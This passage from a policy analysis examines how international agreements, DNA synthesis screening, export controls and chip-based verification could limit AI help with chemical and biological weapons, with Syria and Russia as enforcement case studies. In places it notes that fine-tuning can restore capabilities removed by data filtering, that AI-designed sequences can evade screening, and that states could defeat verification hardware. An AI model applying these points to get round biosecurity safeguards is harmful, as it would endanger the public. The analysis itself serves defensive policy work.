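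An agreement would therefore have to act before release, either by stopping the developer from publishing the parameters or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Evo 2's developers tried the second approach, excluding the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues describe a later study in which researchers restored some of the missing ability by training the model further, although the retrained model did only modestly well on the task they tested. Filtering the data still helps because most novices lack the skill to undo it, but it offers much less protection against a trained scientist.

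The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. Developers who publish a model's parameters, architecture and usage instructions under a free licence do not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

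EU law covers the most powerful open models, but some of its duties are hard to carry out once other people have copies. For example, developers cannot report misuse they cannot see. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's code of practice recognises this difficulty and encourages developers of open models to focus instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to later users.

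Many governments would resist a general ban on open models because the case for openness is strong. Özcan and colleagues found little research on the economic value of open-weight models in particular, but GitHub counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as a year earlier, and many of the new contributors came from Asia, Africa and Latin America. A downloaded model also keeps working if a foreign government cuts off access to hosted ones, as the United States did in June 2026. Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which developers publish a model's parameters only when they can show that the risks are manageable. Under this approach, most biology models would stay open and only a few would be in dispute.

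### Biological AI models

Rules that apply above a certain amount of computing power miss most biological models. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Engineers estimate that number with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

The 6 is roughly the number of additions and multiplications that training requires for each parameter and each unit of data. The largest version of Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about nine trillion DNA letters, so the formula gives

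6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴.

The developers' published figure is almost the same, about 2.25 × 10²⁴. Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models released, but its training would have needed more than four times as much computing to reach the EU's threshold. The original Evo has seven billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion letters of data, which puts it below the threshold by a factor of about 800. King and colleagues used both models to design their bacteriophages.

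Language models need so much computing because they learn about nearly everything. A biological model learns from one kind of data, and can become very good at a dangerous task with much less computing. A lower computing threshold for biological models would help to some extent. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold, but the original Evo would not have. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

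Even with a different threshold, the EU's AI Act would still leave out biological models, for two reasons. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose mainly if it can generate language, images or video, and a model that generates DNA sequences does none of these. The Act also exempts models that developers make solely for scientific research. The Commission can declare that a model below the threshold has systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose.

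The number of biological AI tools is a further difficulty. Chan and colleagues report the main findings of a global index of these tools, compiled by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The index lists 1,107 tools from 76 countries, and developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The compilers examined 57 of the most advanced tools in detail and found that 47 had at least one open-source component. Of the tools they judged potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source. They found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

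That last finding is the most troubling, because it suggests that developers do not generally restrict the riskier tools more than the harmless ones. Safeguards also appear to be rare: a survey of 375 biological tools found them in only 3%, or about 11 tools, according to EIN Presswire's *Experts call on Agriculture Minister to close AI-enabled biosecurity gap* (2026), a press release from campaigners for stricter rules. However, neither count measures uplift, because a tool that could be dangerous in a specialist's hands can be useless to a novice.

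An international body could not run expert tests on more than a thousand tools, but it could narrow the list first, as the index did when it selected 57 for closer study. The body could repeat this every year, choosing models by what they can design rather than by their size. It could also pay for the tests, since the typical developer is a university group with no safety staff.

### Developers and governments outside the agreement

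Even if the United States and China both signed an agreement, developers in dozens of other countries could keep releasing biological tools. Members could refuse to let a foreign company sell an unsafe model in their markets, but that threat would do little to deter a university that gives its model away. Members could also ask the platforms that distribute models to remove the most dangerous ones. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 200,000 text-generation models, according to Özcan and colleagues, so removing a model there would make it harder to find. Users could still share copies.

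States' own programmes are a larger omission, and a deliberate one. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024 as the first binding treaty on the subject, leaves out national defence and lets members exempt national security work. The UN's scientific panel has a similar limit. A future agreement would probably make similar exclusions, because few governments would let foreigners test their military systems.

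The weapons treaties contain no such exemption, so a state that used an exempt model to develop a biological weapon would still violate the BWC. The gap remains wide in practice because a treaty ban does not reveal what the model can do.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

For these reasons, many biosecurity experts would rather put the main control where a design becomes a physical thing. Laboratories commonly order DNA from companies that make it to a given sequence. In synthesis screening, software compares each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The same screening applies whether the customer used a hosted chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

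Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily. Jason Gammack, an industry executive, calls this "largely an honor system" (*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*). Screening costs money, delays orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the business. Gammack's company would gain from a law that imposed the same costs on its rivals, but his account of the incentive is convincing and explains why an industry would ask for regulation.

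The US government first issued voluntary guidance on screening in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). A framework of April 2024 made screening a condition of federal research funding, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements:

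- Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers.
- Certified suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check who their customers are, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- New benchtop machines must refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
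- Violators can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Officials will phase in these rules over 340 days, so they take full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*.

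The policy does not bind private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals, so it would probably not cover a lone attacker, who is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers that serve both federally funded and other customers may choose to screen everyone, but they are not required to. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rules cover only new benchtop machines. They encourage manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones, but do not require it. NIST also has a lot to do quickly, and NTI notes that NIST's duties depend on available funding.

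Congress could extend screening to every buyer. Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, have support from both parties, but neither had passed by mid-November. The Senate bill would direct the Commerce Department to make all suppliers of synthetic genes screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June 2026, Altman, Amodei and the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening (The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*). AI companies would clearly benefit from a safeguard that another industry would operate, but DNA makers are asking for the same law.

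### Screening outside the United States

No treaty requires countries to screen DNA orders. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider law on biotechnology, which needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member governments. New Zealand is working on rules. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has a standard for gene synthesis that includes screening, but suppliers don't have to follow it.

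American rules could still influence foreign suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that companies abroad may adopt screening to keep access to American customers, which would spread it through trade rather than diplomacy. The Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* makes the same case about Chinese companies. This is plausible for large exporters, but a foreign company could screen only its American orders, and a supplier that sells only at home would have no reason to change.

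Importing countries can also pressure suppliers to screen. In May 2026 more than 120 people, including AI and biosecurity experts, signed a letter asking Australia's agriculture minister to block imports of synthetic DNA from suppliers that don't. Australian import permits don't require screening, but the signatories say the government could add that condition without a new law.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that their organisation, Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If 80% screened and those suppliers caught nine dangerous orders in ten, a dangerous order placed with a randomly chosen supplier would have a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of being caught. An attacker would look for a lax supplier, so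 Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave it unclear which suppliers are lax. An international body would normally publish a list of who complies, which would conflict with that aim.

Screening also needs constant maintenance, because AI can help people design sequences that work like known threats but look different. Microsoft's researchers reported a weakness of this kind in 2025. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* argues that somebody must pay for regular updates and make sure suppliers install them, and suggests that India could provide this as a cheap service for poorer countries.

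Even perfect screening would not stop every biological attack. It does not cover organisms found in nature or stocks that laboratories already hold, and a state can make DNA in its own facilities. Gronvall therefore calls screening one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against an epidemic of any origin.

### Controls on chemical ingredients

Chemistry has had supply controls for much longer. The CWC's schedules list finished chemical weapons poisons and many precursors, the ingredients for making them. Members may not export chemicals on the first two schedules to countries outside the treaty, and before exporting those on the third to such countries, they must obtain a certificate stating how the buyer will use them.

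The Australia Group adds a second set of export controls. Australia brought the first members together in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly with ingredients from Western companies. The group now consists of 42 countries and the EU, which agree on common lists of precursors, equipment, pathogens and toxins. Each member uses its own law to require export licences for the listed items. If one member refuses a sale because it fears a weapons programme, the others are supposed to consult it before approving the same sale. Members also control unlisted goods when they have reason to think the buyer wants them for a weapon.

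The Australia Group shows that governments can coordinate supply controls without a treaty or an inspectorate. But China and Russia do not belong, and some developing countries see it as a club that denies them technology. Its rules govern exports, so they don't cover purchases within a country. Many ordinary industrial chemicals are too widely used to control, and someone who wants enough poison for a single attack needs far less than CWC members must declare.

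Neither system would control an open-weight AI model. The Australia Group's lists include technical know-how but exempt information in the public domain, which probably covers a model that anyone can download.

### Using both kinds of control

Defenders of model oversight reply that it need not cover everything, because supply controls catch some of what it misses. RAND researchers led by Steph Guerra recommend such a layered strategy, which she discusses in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). The table shows how the layers would apply to four attackers.

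| Attacker | Oversight of large developers' models | Supply controls |
|---|---|---|
| Novice with a hosted chatbot | Filters may refuse to help | Apply if the attacker has to order DNA or a listed chemical |
| Novice with an open-weight model | Only before the model's release | The same |
| Trained scientist with a biological design tool | Usually none | Apply, but screening may miss an unfamiliar sequence |
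| State weapons programme | Probably exempt | Weak, because a state can make its own materials |

An invented example illustrates how much each layer adds. Suppose 100 novices attempt something that requires ordered DNA. Half use hosted chatbots, whose safeguards stop 60% of them, and half use open-weight models with no working safeguards. Model oversight alone would leave 70 attempts. If screening of DNA orders caught 70% of the attempts that reached it, it would leave 30 on its own and 21 when combined with model oversight. If 90 of the 100 novices used open-weight models, oversight alone would leave 94 attempts, while screening alone would still leave 30.

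On these assumptions, screening provides most of the protection, and its share grows as people switch to models they can download. The reply therefore holds for novices who have to buy what they need, but it does much less to answer the objection about states, which can avoid both model oversight and screening. Model oversight is still worth having, partly because it protects screening. If biological design tools became much better at producing sequences that the screening software did not recognise, the 70% figure would fall, and suppliers would need early warning from whoever tested those tools.

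An international body could standardise synthesis screening more easily than model oversight. Testers can run the same sequences through screening software in any country and count how many it flags, which is far quicker and cheaper than measuring how much a chatbot helps a novice. Suppliers mostly want common rules. No government's lead in AI depends on the result, and inspectors would not need access to an unreleased model or the hardware that trained it.

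A complete list of dangerous sequences could itself help someone build a weapon, and China may not accept a list that an American agency maintains. Countries that already resent export controls will want assurance that their scientists can buy DNA as easily as scientists elsewhere. These problems are narrower than the dispute over how much AI help is too much. If governments resolved them, they could enforce a common standard without a new treaty by making it a condition of import permits, as the campaigners in Australia have proposed, or of research grants, as the United States now does.

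## Whether breaches can be detected and punished

A government could adopt a screening standard and then fail to enforce it, and a supplier could claim to screen its orders without doing so. The seventh condition is that someone detects and punishes such breaches. Detection and punishment are separate problems. In Syria, inspectors reported for years that the government's account of its chemical weapons was incomplete, but they could not find the missing weapons. In Russia's case, several governments say they know who carried out a series of poisonings, but no penalty has changed Russia's conduct.

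The answer also depends on who breaks the rule.

| Who breaks the rule | Example | Who might notice | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state | Its army develops a nerve agent with the help of AI | Inspectors, foreign spies, defectors | Other states, or the UN Security Council if no permanent member objects |
| A company | It releases a model without the agreed tests | Regulators, outside testers, employees | Its home government, or any government in whose market it sells |
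| A private person | He uses a model to plan a poisoning | The AI company, suppliers, police | National courts |

Private individuals are easier to punish than states or companies because every country has police and courts, but prison does not deter someone who expects to die in an attack.

### How inspectors could check an AI agreement

Most proposals for checking compliance with AI agreements start with computer chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which use a great deal of electricity and come from very few manufacturers, so inspectors could count them. Ansari found that rules in the EU, the United States and Britain have so far relied on computing figures that companies report themselves, with no independent technical check.

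Three papers describe what could replace that trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how the United States and China might check each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, describes six verification methods that could back each other up. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments be able to pause large training runs and that a worldwide register track each advanced chip from the factory to its user.

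| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Registers of chips and cloud companies' billing records | Who owns or rents large numbers of chips | Billing records exist now, but a worldwide register would be new |
| On-site inspection of data centres | How many chips a site has, and whether any leave | Possible as soon as governments allow it |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether a data centre did the work it declared | Needs more research |
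| Checks built into chips | The same in more detail, and limits on computing | Needs years of research, and then new chips |
| Protected whistleblowers and interviews with staff | Almost any rule | Ready now, but unreliable |

Attached devices would record the data that pass between chips, or the power the chips use. Inspectors would then repeat a sample of the declared work on a separate computer to see whether it gave the same results and needed about the same amount of computing. Both governments would have to trust that computer with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart think would be difficult to arrange. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could defeat both the attached devices and the built-in checks until researchers have made much more progress. Governments can make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access, such as by letting them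 count chips and install cameras.

Whistleblowers need no new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about the breach. If each of n people independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98ⁿ.

If each person on a secret project independently has a 2% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 50 people and 10% with five. A small weapons project may need far fewer staff than a large AI training run, so insiders may be less likely to expose it. Still, Western governments learned much of what they knew about the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme from an insider, Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989.

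### Why a limit on training is easier to check than a ban on misuse

Suppose an agreement requires a licence for any training run above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 290,000 days

to do this alone, so a developer would need about 2,900 such chips for 100 days. In that time a data centre with 10,000 chips has a million chip-days available. If inspectors confirm that declared work used 900,000 of them, the other 100,000 are too few for an unlicensed run. They would have to do the same sum for all the data centres that could work together.

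But the same 100,000 chip-days could train Evo 2, which needed about 65,000 on these assumptions, or the original Evo about 270 times. Using a finished model takes far less computing than training one, and the work looks much like anyone else's. Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. A ban on using AI to make weapons depends on the user's intent, which inspectors can't establish by counting chips or reading power meters. They would also have nothing to examine if the user ran an open-weight model at home.

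A rule that developers must test their models is easier to check than a ban on misuse. Baker and colleagues give the example of an agreement that bars companies from widely deploying a leading model until specified tests have measured how much it increases access to weapons of mass destruction. Inspectors would have to confirm that the company had run the right tests, and that the model it released was the one it had tested. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the tests in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Basic versions of such chips should be available soon, though they may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

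This would prove that a test score was genuine, though not that a model with that score was safe.

### What inspectors found and missed in Syria

Syria is the best recent test of what international inspectors can do about a government that cheats. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013 to avert airstrikes, according to the Associated Press' *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). A few weeks earlier, an attack with the nerve agent sarin had killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus.

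President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities, and that foreign facilities destroyed the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014.

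Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. Inspectors have reported 26 gaps and inconsistencies in it since 2014, and had resolved only seven by May 2026. Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and chlorine at Douma in 2018. The United States responded to both attacks with airstrikes. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights in the organisation. Neither the airstrikes nor the suspension made Assad give up the hidden weapons.

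Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In May 2026, inspectors working with the new authorities found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). In August the inspectors verified the destruction of 42 empty aerial bombs. It was the first time since 2014 that they had verified the destruction of chemical munitions in Syria, according to *The situation in the Middle East* (United Nations, 2026). The Executive Council had already restored Syria's rights in July.

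Inspection removed a large arsenal that Assad might otherwise have used, and it revealed discrepancies in his account early. But the inspectors could not find the rest while they relied on the government they suspected to provide access, documents and witnesses. By the summer of 2026, the new authorities had arranged 32 visits and handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, and specialists from the old programme had given interviews.

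Even with this help, the work is slow and the result uncertain. The OPCW suspects that more than 100 undeclared locations were connected to the programme, and its teams visited just over 20 places between March 2025 and May 2026. At that pace, visiting 100 would take nearly six years. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that in early November inspectors identified more equipment that they believe belonged to the programme. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, told Arms Control Today that he doubts the declaration will ever be completely accurate.

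An AI inspectorate would have the same difficulty finding anything a state did not declare. Large data centres are easier to find than empty bombs because of their size and power use, but a copy of a model is much easier to hide than either.

### Russia and the veto

Britain blames Russian operatives for the 2018 Novichok attack in Salisbury, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, a member of the public. Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning with a related agent in 2020 and died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden told the OPCW that samples from his body showed he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. The Director-General replied that the CWC covers such a poisoning, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Russia denies responsibility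 for the poisonings.

After three visits at Ukraine's request, OPCW experts confirmed that several samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas. The CWC lets police use such agents for riot control but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare. Ukraine had reported more than 10,000 breaches by October 2025, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*. Russia has made its own accusations against Ukraine.

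The OPCW has not named anyone responsible because its members have not asked it to. In 2018 they gave it the power to identify attackers, but only in Syria, and they must decide on any other country case by case, according to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General to the Conference of the States Parties* (2025). Ukraine therefore investigated for itself and published a report in November 2026. Britain says the OPCW's staff confirmed that the report's methods met their standards. It also says the report clearly shows Russian forces using riot control agents (Department for Energy Security & Net Zero). Britain now wants the OPCW itself to identify those responsible.

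Russia has faced some penalties. More than 20 countries expelled its diplomats after the Salisbury attack, Western governments imposed sanctions, and in 2023 it lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council. But Britain says Russian forces still use toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Governments have already punished Russia so heavily for the invasion that a further penalty for using tear gas may make little difference.

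The strongest penalties would have to come from the Security Council, which can order sanctions that bind every UN member. OPCW members can refer grave cases to the Council, and any BWC member can complain to it about another. But each of the Council's five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto a resolution, including one directed against itself or an ally. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end a joint UN and OPCW investigation that had blamed Syrian forces for chemical attacks. The following year, other governments gave the job to the OPCW, where no country has a veto, but the OPCW cannot impose sanctions that bind every UN member.

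The same obstacle would apply to AI. The United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could not punish either country for allowing a dangerous model to be released.

Under a mechanism dating from 1987, any UN member can ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack, and he does not need the Council's approval to do so. He can send a team, drawing on a list that in 2022 included about 500 experts and 80 laboratories. Because the BWC has no inspectors, this is the only international means of investigating a suspected biological attack. Secretaries-General have used it three times, always for alleged chemical attacks. The teams found no proof of an attack in Mozambique or Azerbaijan in 1992, but confirmed that chemical weapons were used in Syria in 2013.

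The mechanism covers the use of a weapon, not its development, so investigators would arrive only after an attack. They would also need the government's permission to visit the site. They might establish that an outbreak was deliberate, but to learn whether an AI model had helped, they would need the attacker's computer or a company's records. The mechanism gives them no power to demand either.

### Fines in Europe and promises in Washington

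The European Commission has much stronger powers over companies. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order developers to reduce a serious risk, and restrict a model's sale in the EU or remove it from the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

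A developer breaks the law if it fails to assess the risk or refuses to hand over information, so the Commission does not have to prove that anyone made a weapon. Officials can establish either breach far more easily than a user's purpose. The developer also has EU customers and income that it would not want to lose.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any fine or market restriction under these powers so far, so it is uncertain whether it would act against a large American developer over a biological risk, especially if the US government objected. The powers also do not cover most biological AI models.

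The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though President Trump called it "morally binding". He signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety.

The auditors might still find a failure that a company had missed or concealed, such as Anthropic leaving biological filters off for 11 months. If they published the finding, the company could lose customers, and Congress or a regulator might respond. But a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could leave the accord without a legal penalty.

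### Whether an unenforceable rule is worth having

Sceptics argue that a rule nobody can enforce is worthless, and a simple model shows what they have in mind. A government or company that considers only its own interests will break a rule if

G − C > d × F,

where G is what it gains, C is the cost of hiding the breach, d is the chance that others detect and punish it, and F is the cost of the punishment. Suppose a company could gain €100 million by skipping a test, at no cost to hide it, and has a 20% chance of a €900 million fine. The expected fine is €180 million, so it runs the test. If the only punishment is €50 million in lost business, the expected loss is €10 million and it skips the test. For a permanent member of the Security Council, the chance of UN sanctions is practically zero.

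An unenforced rule can do harm if only some countries obey it. The Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme after joining the BWC, while the United States had already given up its own. Baker and colleagues expect the risk of similar cheating to make governments hesitate to limit their AI development unless they can check that their rivals are doing so too.

However, a rule can raise C even when nobody punishes the breach. Assad, for example, could not openly build, test or store the weapons he had kept. Ansari argues that checks in AI hardware do not have to be impossible to defeat, as long as they reveal tampering. A state would then have to weigh the risk of exposure as well as the technical difficulty, much as it does when nuclear inspectors seal equipment.

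Rules also set a norm. Russia and Assad's Syria both denied using chemical weapons rather than claiming a right to them, which suggests they thought admitting it would hurt them. That harm is real, but it is smaller if other states don't respond to breaches. Britain told the OPCW's members in November that the norm was under greater pressure than at any time since they signed the convention.

The best reply is that governments would arrest someone preparing a chemical or biological terrorist attack even without foreign pressure, because their own citizens could be the victims. Islamic State, for example, used chemical weapons against people on several sides of Syria's civil war. An agreement to stop AI models from helping such groups would require something most governments already want, and a state that complied while its rival cheated would lose no military advantage.

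Even when countries share an interest in preventing harm, each may be tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose delaying a model would cost one country €100 million and prevent €300 million of expected harm, spread evenly over ten countries including that one. The delay is worthwhile for the ten together, but the country bearing the cost avoids only €30 million of harm. The other nine could make the delay worthwhile for that country by sharing the cost or by refusing to buy the model until its developer had tested it. Either approach takes much less enforcement than stopping a state's own weapons programme, and the inspections in Syria and the penalties on Russia have not been enough to do that.
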